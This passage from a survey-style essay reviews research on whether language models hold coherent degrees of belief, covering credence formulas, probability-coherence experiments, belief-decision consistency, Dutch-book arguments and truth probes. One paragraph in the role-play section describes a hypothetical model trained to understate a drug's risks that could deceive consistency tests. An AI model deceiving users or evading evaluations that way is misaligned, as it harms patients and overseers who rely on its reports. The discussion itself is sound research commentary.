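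That is still too low, because a fifth of the probability belongs to replies that avoid the question. A model that nearly always declined to answer would have a low total for p and for not-p, however sure it was. So they also add up the probabilities of all the ways of dissenting, ds(p), and leave out everything else:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

In the example, the credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

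A researcher could instead tell the model to answer only "yes" or "no". Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to, because the instruction changes the text the model is continuing, and they want a method that works for any model as it is. They accept that counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough in practice. In this example, doing so gives 0.50 / 0.66, or about 0.76.

They also leave out phrases such as "I am quite sure that the shop is shut". A coherent speaker says she is sure only if her credence is high. A researcher may want to test whether a model does the same, but couldn't if the phrase had already raised the credence.

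To find the credence in not-p, the researcher has to ask a new question, "Is it the case that the shop is not shut?" Suppose assent now has a probability of 0.32 and dissent 0.48. The credence in not-p is 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40, and the two credences sum to 1.15.

If Hofweber and colleagues had defined the credence in not-p as 1 minus the credence in p, every model would have passed this test of coherence by definition. They hold that a rational believer's assent to not-p should match her dissent from p, but that someone can have credences without meeting this standard. They expect some models to fail it. A model trained only to predict text that contradicts itself may well have credences above 0.5 in both p and not-p.

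### Ten questions about one case

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested two systems for this kind of incoherence. One was Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev reads a description of a case and a question about it, and returns a probability instead of text. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model with downloadable weights, which they ran without written reasoning.

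The experiment used 160 cases. In 100 of them, the system had to decide whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. In the other 60, it read passages from a medical study and decided whether they supported a positive, negative or inconclusive answer to the study's question. Every question stated that exactly one of the three possible labels applied.

Li and colleagues asked ten questions about each case. For each of the three labels, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which of the three applied. The axioms of probability determine how the answers must be related. The table gives the average size of the errors, with Qwen's probabilities taken from the first token of its answer.

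| What coherence requires | Jev | Qwen, first token |
|---|---|---|
| "X" and "not X" sum to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| "X" and "Y or Z" sum to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| "X", "Y" and "Z" sum to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "Y or Z" equals "Y" plus "Z" | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "Not X" equals "Y or Z" | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| "Y" is no more probable than "not X" or "Y or Z" | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| "X" is as probable in a yes/no question as in the choice among three | 0.091 | 0.131 |

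Three labels for each of 160 cases gave 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. In 196 of these pairs, Qwen's first-token probabilities were below 0.5 for both the statement and its negation, so a program that acted on them would have rejected both. For example, the average probability was 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment".

Li and colleagues then asked Qwen to write down its probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead. The average error for a statement and its negation fell from 0.293 to 0.122. The average sum of the pair's probabilities rose from below 1 to above it, from about 0.74 with first-token probabilities to about 1.05 with written ones. Qwen now rejected both statements in only 10 pairs, but accepted both in 47.

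Both tests used the same weights, cases and questions, apart from the instruction about how to answer, so at least part of the incoherence came from the readout. The first-token readout is close to the yes/no version of Hofweber and colleagues' formula, though the model is told to reply with one word. Qwen is very incoherent if their formula gives its credences, and much less so if the written numbers do. Keeling and Street's doubt about deriving credences from token probabilities has some force here, since the results don't show which set of numbers to prefer.

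Jev's errors were smaller but followed a pattern. It gave statements about a single label an average probability of 0.38. The average should have been one third, because exactly one of the three labels applied in each case. The three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 in 159 of the 160 cases. When Jev chose among all three labels in one question, its probabilities always summed to 1, because it returns a complete distribution over the options.

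### Noise, wording and confidence

One system can look less coherent than another for reasons that have little to do with how well its credences fit together. Li and colleagues checked several of these reasons.

Jev gives slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. This noise alone would keep its answers for a statement and its negation from summing to exactly 1. Li and colleagues asked Jev each question twice and found that its answers moved by 0.012 on average. They calculated that a coherent system with this much noise would show an error of about 0.013. Jev's error was five times as large, and averaging its two answers barely changed the result.

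The errors did not come mainly from confusing wording. A model could misread "The label is not contradiction", which is close to a double negative, but when Li and colleagues removed the labels "contradiction" and "negative", Qwen's first-token error rose from 0.293 to 0.385. Qwen also gave too little probability to "Y or Z", which means the same as "not X" without using "not", and the shortfall was larger than for "not X".

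Probabilities close to 0 or 1 usually leave less room for error, so a system that gives most statements 0.02 or 0.98 may look more coherent than one that gives them 0.4 or 0.6 only because it is more confident. Li and colleagues therefore compared the systems on the 253 pairs where their probabilities for the statement "the label is X" were within 0.1 of each other. Jev's error was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, and the gap between them was as large as before.

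The two systems also differed in where their errors occurred. Jev's average error was 0.142 on statements to which it gave a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 on those where it was most confident. Qwen's error was nearly the same on both, at 0.296 and 0.272. In many pairs where Qwen gave "the label is X" a probability near 0, it still gave "the label is not X" a probability well below 1.

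Li and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of question. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its error for a statement and its negation, so some of what they measured as incoherence may be a general sensitivity to wording. Their results also cover only one small language model, with its reasoning switched off. They cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed almost exactly to 1.

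A coherent system can also be useless. If a system gave every label X a probability of one third and every "not X" two thirds, it would pass all the checks without using any information about the case.

### Answers within a conversation

Qwen received each of the ten questions separately, so it could not see its other answers. Goldstein's distinction between the agent of the model and the agent of the context suggests that a model might be more consistent when it can see them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. Across different conversations, models often gave probabilities that did not sum to 1, gave a statement a higher probability than something it entails, or changed an event's probability when its description changed.

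Researchers had found incoherence of this kind in earlier models. Zhu and Griffiths found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) that the models' deviations from probability theory were systematic and resembled those of people. According to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), other work had shown that larger models break such rules less often than smaller ones.

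It is harder to stay coherent when new evidence arrives. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of having a disease, and says that a test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. By Bayes' rule, its credence after a positive test should be

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

If the model says 0.9 instead, its numbers conflict with one another, whatever the true figures for the disease and the test. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) developed techniques for measuring internal inconsistencies in models' probabilistic beliefs, and their conclusion is the paper's title, *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. *From Prompts to Posteriors* likewise found that models that answered without written reasoning did not update accurately in either of its two test settings, regardless of developer or release date.

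A model's full beliefs can also change for no good reason as a conversation goes on. This is difficult to measure with ordinary questions, because a model that knows the right answer will give it both before and after the conversation continues, and so will look consistent because it is good at the task. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by writing multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. They could then check whether the model kept its first answer after the text had grown longer. The design also let them separate failures of reasoning from biases.

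Increasing a model's size did not by itself make it more consistent. Further training on computer code and mathematics did make models more consistent in this sense, but the same models made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that a model can keep the same belief as a conversation develops even if its text looks inconsistent. A researcher who checks only whether the sentences in a transcript contradict each other could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

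### Stated probabilities and decisions

If Ann says the shop is probably shut but walks there to buy bread, her neighbours may doubt that she meant what she said. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked in one context for the probability of a diagnosis, and in another for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and persistent crying in children, with 200 patients in each. The models, all from 2025, were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning.

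A cautious doctor and a bold one can make different decisions given the same probability, so Yamin and colleagues tested two conditions that should hold whatever a model's aims are.

One condition is that a model's stated probability should reflect all the information the model has that is relevant to its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease, then diagnoses it in half of them and rules it out in the rest. If the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model's decisions used information that its stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues found this for every model on every task, though the effect was mostly small. Adding the models' decisions to their stated probabilities reduced the squared error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others.

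An agent that stated random numbers and made random decisions would meet this condition, since its decisions would contain no information about the patients. So the other condition is that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model should move towards decisions that make more sense if the patient is ill. In nine of the 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions clearly did so at every step. In six, the results were compatible with this but did not establish it, and in one, Llama on the fever task, the decisions moved the wrong way at some point.

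Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. If half of a group of patients are over 50, and a model gives those over 50 a 30% chance of heart disease and the others 10%, it should give a patient of unknown age 20%. The models' errors on such tests were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical program trained on the real data. The models whose decisions best matched their probabilities did not reliably have the most consistent probabilities. A model can therefore act on its stated probabilities even when they are incoherent, as people often do.

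### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) suppose that a hidden number z, between 0 and 1, affects everything the model says and does about a given case. They test whether an observer who estimates z from some of the model's answers can predict the rest, rather than treating any one answer as the model's credence.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's details, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the question was whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment, and the question was which of two groups would have the higher average result.

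For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs from separate prompts:

- one probability as a number
- two multiple-choice judgements of how likely the event was
- one plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient
- four decisions with a stated threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 20%"
- four bets, with different amounts to win
- four decisions with stated costs for the two kinds of mistake

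The last twelve form matching sets of three. Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the average gain from accepting is

r × p − 1 × (1 − p)

The average gain is above zero when p is more than 1 / (r + 1). With r = 2, someone who cares only about the average gain should accept when p is above one third. She should also screen a person whose probability of disease is above one third, if missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy person. So the same threshold appears in three different framings.

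Like a theory with unlimited fragments, a theory that let z affect the answers in any way at all would fit any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder therefore required a simple relation. For each yes-or-no decision,

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability x is log(x / (1 − x)). For each question, α and β are fixed across all cases, and β must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. For example, if α is 1.39 and β is 2, a model answers "yes" 20% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is one third, and 80% of the time when z is 0.5. The probability that the model states should average z, with some scatter.

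Thirteen yes-or-no decisions can come out in 2¹³, or 8,192, different ways. If each decision had an exact threshold on the scale of z, raising z from 0 to 1 would switch the decisions from "no" to "yes" in a fixed order, and at most 14 of those 8,192 patterns could occur. Real answers include some randomness, so some exceptions are consistent with the theory, but if it is correct, most answers should still follow the order.

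Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. They predicted all 13 decisions from the three judgements of probability, and the judgements from the decisions. Their main measure was how often the prediction put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Scores rose with general capability across the nine models, and the weakest scored much lower.

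When Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two domains and two framings, it also accurately predicted the strongest models' decisions in the third domain and the third framing. For weaker models, its predictions in new settings were significantly worse. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions for any group of models. This result counts against the idea that a model has one fragment of belief for questions about probability and another for decisions, at least in these tasks.

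For the best models, the single stated probability was nearly as useful as all the other answers together, giving over 90% of the predictive success above chance. Asking a strong model for its probability is therefore reasonable, though Li and colleagues' results for Qwen show that this can't be assumed for every model.

Framing clearly affected the weaker models, which often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. Suppose such a model gives an event a 60% probability but refuses a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the model may still have a settled belief, with the same degree of belief behind both answers but converted into each on a different scale. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers give different readings for the same temperature, but you can calculate one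 from the other. The model might also be risk-averse, as many people are. These effects were largely absent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model Smolin and Wilder examined for them.

### Branched reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also used their method to compare a model with the separate conversations it takes part in. They took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason in writing about each case five times. At the end of each piece of reasoning, they sampled five separate estimates of the event's probability. Each case had 25 estimates, five for each piece of reasoning.

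Which reasoning came first typically explained around half of the variation among the answers to a case. It would have explained none of the variation if answers from the same group were no more alike than answers from different groups, and all of it if the five answers in each group were identical.

In a further test, they collected all 16 outputs after each piece of reasoning. An observer could predict a model's decisions from its probabilities, or the reverse, even when the two came after different pieces of reasoning about the same case. The predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both came after the same reasoning.

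In these results, the weights give different conversations similar degrees of belief, and the reasoning in each one then moves them apart. Two sisters might likewise start with similar opinions about a neighbour and reach different ones after thinking about him separately. This counts against both the view that every conversation has the same beliefs and the view that each starts afresh. But part of the effect could arise without any lasting state apart from the text. If the reasoning ends by calling the disease "fairly unlikely", a model can answer the later questions by turning those words into a number.

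Wilder adds in a blog post that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that to have them, it must be predictable as a roughly rational agent, much as Dennett held. Even this may not distinguish belief from calculation. A hospital could write a program that combines a patient's age and blood pressure into one risk score and calculates all 16 answers from it. The program would pass Smolin and Wilder's test for kidney disease almost perfectly. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that language models have beliefs.

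### The reasons that models give

Coherence also concerns whether a believer's stated reasons fit what she does. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, and to name the attribute that had mattered most. Each option had four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, each rated low, medium or high. Neither option was ever better on all four.

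For each of four models, with and without reasoning, they used the choices in 400 problems to estimate how much weight each attribute had. Suppose the weights for drugs are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.5 for safety and 0.3 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability, and drug B is two levels better on safety. The score for A is

1.2 + 0.3 − (2 × 0.5) = 0.5

The score is above zero, so the formula predicts A, and efficacy contributes most to that prediction. If the model chooses A but its explanation lists durability as the most important factor, the explanation does not match the weights behind its choices.

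On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices. The attribute the model named made the largest contribution only 61.0% of the time, compared with 25% for an attribute named at random. Asking the model in a new context to score the importance of each attribute did no better, at 61.3%. When Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the border on the label, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, so they were not picking words carelessly.

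Some of the mismatches were close calls between two attributes. In the quarter of cases where the top attribute led by the most, the model named a different one only 11% of the time. To test which account was right when the formula and the model disagreed, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the description in 314 such cases. Removing the attribute the formula identified changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, and removing the one the model named changed it in 36%. So the model's past choices were often a better guide than its own report to what its choice depended on.

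Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have at most "superficial beliefs", meaning stable tendencies that guide their choices in one kind of problem and that they can only partly describe. The evidence comes from invented problems with neat lists of attributes. The choices show which attributes a model favours, but favouring an attribute is closer to having a priority than to having a belief about how the drugs will work.

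### Role-play, lying and learned consistency

A model's answers can be perfectly consistent without expressing its beliefs, if it has any, because the model may be playing a role.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests whether a model believes a false claim it has made by asking follow-up questions whose answers should depend on that belief. For example, a model that has said the earth is flat might be asked to plan a flight from Chile to Australia. A grader then decides whether the answer fits the claim, conflicts with it, is noncommittal or makes no sense. A route that only makes sense on a globe is good evidence that the model didn't believe the earth was flat. If the model plans a route for a flat earth, it may believe the claim or may be staying in character.

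A game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) raises a similar difficulty. One player sees a list of numbers, secretly picks one and answers questions about it. A language model acting as referee looks for answers that cannot all be true, such as early ones that imply the number is below 5 and a later one that implies it is above 5. A player who never picked a number could still satisfy the referee by giving answers that left at least one number possible, then choosing one at the end.

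Hofweber and colleagues say that their formula does not work for a model that has learned to lie, because the formula measures only the belief that a model reveals when it answers. To call an answer a lie, we would need to know what the model believes apart from what it says, and they leave open whether anyone can find that out. A model's decisions don't settle whether it is lying either. Suppose a company trains a model to understate a drug's risks. The model tells patients that the risk is 2%, and it recommends the drug as an honest adviser who believed that figure would. The model could meet both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions, and they acknowledge that a sophisticated enough agent could deceive their tests. A researcher who suspected deception would have to look for evidence in the model's activations.

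Finally, a model may have learned consistency as a way of talking. Researchers have proposed training methods that reward answers for obeying logical rules. A model trained this way might learn to subtract a probability from 1 whenever a question contains "not".

Qwen's written probabilities may be an example of such a habit, even without special training. Of the 960 numbers it wrote, 70% were either 0.95 or 0.05. If a model writes 0.95 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no", its probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to exactly 1 when it accepts one and rejects the other, and to 1.9 when it accepts both. This fits Li and colleagues' findings. Qwen's written numbers were off by more than 0.1 in only 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for Jev, but those errors were large. The coherence of Qwen's numbers may show little more than that it usually said "yes" to one statement and "no" to the other.

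A habit of writing two probabilities that sum to 1 would not by itself make a model's bets agree with its decisions about screening patients. Agreement across different kinds of decision is therefore better evidence of an underlying degree of belief than a correct sum.

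## Why predicting text can produce contradictory answers

Language models learn from people who disagree, so it isn't surprising that they sometimes contradict themselves. But a model can give contradictory answers even if every author it learned from was consistent, and even if it predicts their writing perfectly.

### Three consistent authors

Ann, Bo and Cleo have each written about the same shop.

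| | It opens on Sundays (p) | It sells bread (q) | It opens on Sundays and sells bread (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bo | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author is consistent, but if the three settle each question by majority vote, the group's answers cannot all be true. Social choice theorists call this a *discursive dilemma*.

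Majority votes on only two sentences cannot conflict in this way. Any two majorities of the same group share a member, so at least one consistent author accepts both results. With three sentences, there may be no author who accepts all three results, as is the case here.

*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson 2022) uses this to explain why language models contradict themselves. Suppose a model learns from equal amounts of text by Ann, Bo and Cleo, and gives "yes" a probability equal to the share of the three who would say it. These probabilities are 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for "p and q". If the model always picks the likelier answer, it answers "yes" to p and "yes" to q, but "no" to "p and q".

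The probabilities are coherent. Someone who thought each author equally likely to be right about the shop would assign these same probabilities. The contradiction appears only when the program turns each probability into an answer separately.

### An experiment with simulated authors

In 2021 the model XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Betz and Richardson tested whether disagreement among consistent authors could cause such loops. They created 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 simulated authors, who wrote in an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which we can read as "taller than" and "shorter than". Each author had a consistent ranking by height. Each group produced 101,000 short texts, on which Betz and Richardson trained a small model from scratch. They then hid the relation in a sentence and treated the model's probability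 for "taller than" as its degree of belief.

When more than two thirds of the authors could state a view about a sentence, the model's probability was usually close to the share who accepted it, but the two often differed widely when few authors had a view.

Betz and Richardson tested whether models obeyed constraints such as "if a is taller than b and b is taller than c, then a is taller than c." Some models violated as many as one in five. Models tended to violate more constraints when the authors' vote shares also violated more, with a correlation of 0.54. This supports the explanation, but the correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models, so there were probably other causes.

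Their test was also stricter than probability theory. It counted probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for three sentences that cannot all be true as a violation. But these credences are coherent for someone who is sure that exactly one of the sentences is false and gives them chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the false one. A companion paper, Betz and Richardson's *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), tested similar models against the rules of probability as well as logic. After ordinary training, the models did not satisfy both.

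To remedy this, Betz and Richardson trained each model further on texts it had written. They started each text with sentences the model strongly believed, and the model continued it. Because Betz and Richardson's training texts had often contained conclusions, the model had learned to draw them. It sometimes wrote a conclusion it had given a low probability, and training on that sentence raised the probability.

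Among models trained on groups of 15 authors who disagreed widely and could state only some of their beliefs, violations fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the authors' original texts brought no comparable improvement. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, which summarizes both papers, describes the models' first views as "hearsay" and says that self-training reduced the inconsistencies without eliminating them.

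The simulated world contained no facts about who was taller, so the experiment could not show whether the revised beliefs were more accurate. Betz and Richardson also left open whether discursive dilemmas cause the inconsistencies of models trained on natural language, and whether the remedy would work in those models.

### The same question in two styles

A model that stated proportions instead of majority verdicts would give coherent answers to the questions about Ann, Bo and Cleo's shop. But it could still contradict itself if asked the same question in a different style. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves this with a simple case.

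Suppose a model learns from two authors who write equally often. One always says a shop is open and writes formally 80% of the time. The other always says it is shut and writes informally 80% of the time. After a formal question, a perfect predictor gives "open" a probability of 0.8, because the text probably comes from the first author. After an informal question, it gives 0.2. A bookmaker could sell the model a one-dollar bet on "open" for 80 cents in one chat, buy the same bet back for 20 cents in another, and keep 60 cents whether the shop is open or not.

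More text from the same writers would not help, since the predictor is already perfect. Its probabilities are reasonable as predictions of text, because style is evidence about who is writing. But the way a customer asks about the shop's hours is no evidence about whether the shop is open.

### Three hypotheses about a raffle

Goldstein argues that no next-word predictor can be ideally rational, however much text or computing power its developers use. His argument has three assumptions.

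- *The model's probabilities respect meaning.* For example, the probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" equals the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?"
- *The model is uncertain.* It spreads its probability over several hypotheses, and the likeliest has less than half the weight.
- *Each question comes in a separate chat.* The program replies with the likeliest answer or a sampled one.

Suppose Ann and Bo have entered a raffle with one prize, and the model is unsure what share of the tickets each holds. A is the proposition that Ann wins, and B that Bo wins. The numbers in the table are Goldstein's.

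| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. When someone asks how likely Ann is to win, the model answers "30%" because that answer has a weight of 0.4, while "10%" and "20%" have 0.3 each. For the same reason, it answers "40%" for Bo. But the second and third hypotheses both give "30%" for "Ann or Bo", so that answer has a combined weight of 0.6 and the model chooses it over "70%". The model therefore gives Ann or Bo a lower chance of winning than Bo alone. As with the authors in the shop example, there is a separate vote on each question.

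If the model bets at these prices, it is sure to lose $40. It pays $30 for a bet that returns $100 if Ann wins and $40 for a similar bet on Bo, and it sells for $30 a bet that pays the buyer $100 if either of them wins. These trades leave it $40 down whoever wins, because it collects $100 and pays out $100 if Ann or Bo wins, and no more money changes hands if someone else does.

Goldstein compares the model with a person who has the same three hypotheses. She would average them, so her credence that Ann will win would be

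0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%

Her credence in B would be 25% and in "A or B" 46%, which is the sum of the other two.

Sampling makes the model's individual answers less reliable. If the program draws each answer separately, the first two add up to the third only about 17% of the time. But if someone asked each question in many separate chats and averaged the replies, the averages would approach 21%, 25% and 46%.

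Goldstein finds the same problem in choices. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.4 to the preference order A, B, C, and 0.2 each to the orders B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. Asked about two options at a time, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a weight of 0.6. It would pay a small amount for each exchange and end up with the option it started with.

A weight below one half does not always make the answers in the raffle example incoherent. If the third hypothesis gave 20%, 30% and 50%, the most likely answers would be 30%, 40% and 70%, which add up. Goldstein can still find a conflict by asking whether the chance of "A or B" is either 30% or 50%. The second and third hypotheses have a combined weight of 0.6, so the model would say "yes" even though it had already answered "70%".

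### Do the probabilities respect meaning?

Existing models often fail Goldstein's first assumption. Qwen's first-token probabilities for statements and their negations were inconsistent, and the fine-tuned GPT-3 could not reverse the facts it had learned. Failing the assumption does not make these models coherent. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) argues that giving different probabilities to sentences with the same meaning is enough to expose a model to sure losses.

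A model could avoid contradictions if its probabilities departed in the right way from those the questions' meanings require. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether Ann will win, 0.4 for Bo, and therefore 0.8 for one of the two. It answers "no", "no" and "yes", which contradict each other, as in the lottery paradox. If it instead gave "yes" a probability below 0.5 for the third question, it would answer "no" to all three, which is consistent.

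This solution would make a model's predictions of text worse. If 40% of people write that Ann will win and another 40% write that Bo will, about 80% should accept that one of them will win. Training rewards a model for matching that figure, so Goldstein expects training to work against the solution, though he leaves the question for experiments to settle.

### Can training remove the uncertainty?

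Goldstein gives two reasons why a model will remain uncertain. People write different things about how likely an event is, so a model predicts their writing best by spreading probability over several answers. Developers also use training methods that discourage extreme predictions.

The first reason applies to predicting text, but developers can also train a model to forecast events, for example by rewarding it for a low Brier score. If Ann's real chance of winning is 21%, the answer "21%" then gets the best score on average, even if nobody ever wrote that number. A model trained this way could average the hypotheses internally and then give "21%" nearly all of its token probability. Goldstein considers this possibility and replies that it goes against the nature of next-word prediction. His reply gives a reason not to expect this from pre-training, but it doesn't show that further training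 cannot produce it.

Some models usually give the same answer when asked the same question again. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models for the probabilities of various stock returns, one question per session. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. A model that chose among three answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would give the same answer five times in a row only about 1.5% of the time. So GPT-OSS-120B was probably much less uncertain about most of these questions than the model in Goldstein's example.

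It was still slightly incoherent. On average, a bookmaker could guarantee a profit of about 0.2 cents per dollar of the bets' possible payouts, compared with 13 cents in Goldstein's example and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent of the fifteen. Averaging the five answers helped only a little, because they were nearly always the same. Concentrating the probability on one answer to each question therefore doesn't guarantee coherence, because the answers to different questions also have to fit together.

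Developers could train models directly for coherence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalizing a model by the size of the best sure-loss bet against it. Researchers can calculate this penalty from the model's answers and the logical relations between the questions, without knowing which events happen.

Dragonevskiy trained small models to give probabilities that a bettor couldn't exploit. This training cut the guaranteed profit from bets on statements and their negations to about a hundredth of its original level, but in half the runs the models ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded well-calibrated probabilities solved this without reducing accuracy on the task. In a larger model, with seven billion parameters, incoherence was close to zero, but the model was also almost certain about most statements, so some of its coherence may have come from overconfidence.

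### Reasoning first and staying in one chat

In Goldstein's example, the model answers immediately. A model that reasons in writing could list the three hypotheses, calculate the average and answer "21%".

*From Prompts to Posteriors* shows that current models can do this kind of arithmetic. In one test, Gemma 4 31B had to work out which of four invented proteins had produced a measurement, given the probabilities for each. It gave the two serious candidates 64% and 36% when it answered without reasoning, and the correct 97% and 3% when it reasoned first.

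Models that reasoned still contradicted themselves across separate chats. Gemini 2.5 Pro, set to a low level of reasoning, gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and a candidate who was not a Democrat a 55% chance. Gemma, using reasoning, gave a higher probability to Russia controlling at least 75% of Donbass by a certain date than to it controlling at least 70%. Unlike the protein task, a question about an election doesn't supply the numbers for the calculation, so the model has to estimate them anew in each chat, and a different wording or sample can change its estimates.

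When the models answered the questions in separate chats, almost every combination of model and probability rule produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, Gemini's violation rate was 10%, and Gemma broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios. Similarly, when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero.

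Goldstein accepts that his argument does not apply to a single conversation, where a model that has answered "30%" for A and "40%" for B can then answer "70%" for "A or B". But the order of the questions would then matter. If someone asked about "A or B" first, the model would answer "30%", because that answer has a weight of 0.6. To stay consistent, it would have to give Ann 10% or 20% and Bo the rest of the 30%. Each conversation would be coherent, but the model would put the chance that Ann or Bo wins at 70% in one and 30% in the other, on the same evidence about the raffle. This makes it doubtful that the model had a settled credence before the conversation began, even if it keeps to one afterwards.

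### Coherent states behind incoherent answers

Goldstein imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can control only its token probabilities. He argues that her bets would be incoherent, even though she would have beliefs and might use the first letters of her bets to spell "help". Incoherent outputs therefore don't rule out a coherent source. Her incoherence also depends on the assumption of uncertainty, because if she could set the probabilities freely, she could give "21%" nearly all the weight and bet coherently.

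In the raffle example, the weights determine a coherent set of credences of 21%, 25% and 46%, so one could say that the model has these credences and reports them badly. Goldstein replies that such internal states do not function as beliefs, because people act on their beliefs together with their desires, while the program chooses text only by how probable it is. He admits that this reason is not decisive, since a network could contain states that function like beliefs and desires and determine the token probabilities. His other reason is that the resulting actions would still be incoherent, which again depends on the three assumptions.

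If those assumptions hold, a model's answers in separate chats cannot all express one coherent set of credences. The strictest form of interpretationism then implies that the model as a whole has no beliefs. Most theories of belief require only some coherence, so under them whether the model has beliefs may depend on how often the conflicts occur, which the argument does not establish. Goldstein expects conflicts between yes-or-no answers to be common, because almost any uncertainty can produce them, but he is less sure that conflicts between choices are.

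Conflicting yes-or-no answers may also be weak evidence against belief. Some philosophers, including Matthew Mandelkern and Kevin Dorst, think people can reasonably assert whichever answer they find most likely. Someone with coherent credences could then give Ann and Bo each a 0.4 chance of winning, and say that Ann won't win, that Bo won't win, and that one of them will. Anyone who knew those credences could predict all three statements.

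## Coherence inside the model

Goldstein's example of a person trapped inside a language model shows that conflicting answers can come from a coherent source. Ann's neighbours cannot look inside her head to see what she believes about the shop, but researchers can record every number that a model computes. They have searched these numbers for something that marks sentences as true or false, and tested whether the marks are consistent with one another.

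### How a probe works

Researchers usually train a truth probe in four steps.

1. They collect statements and label each one true or false. For example, "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is true and "Rome is the name of a country" is false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer for its last word. A word's activations depend only on that word and the ones before it, so in "The earth is round" only the activations for "round" can reflect the whole statement.
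3. An algorithm adjusts the probe until its outputs are close to the labels.
4. They test the probe on new statements.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. The probe receives only the activations and never the words.

The simplest kind is a *linear probe*. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

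p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

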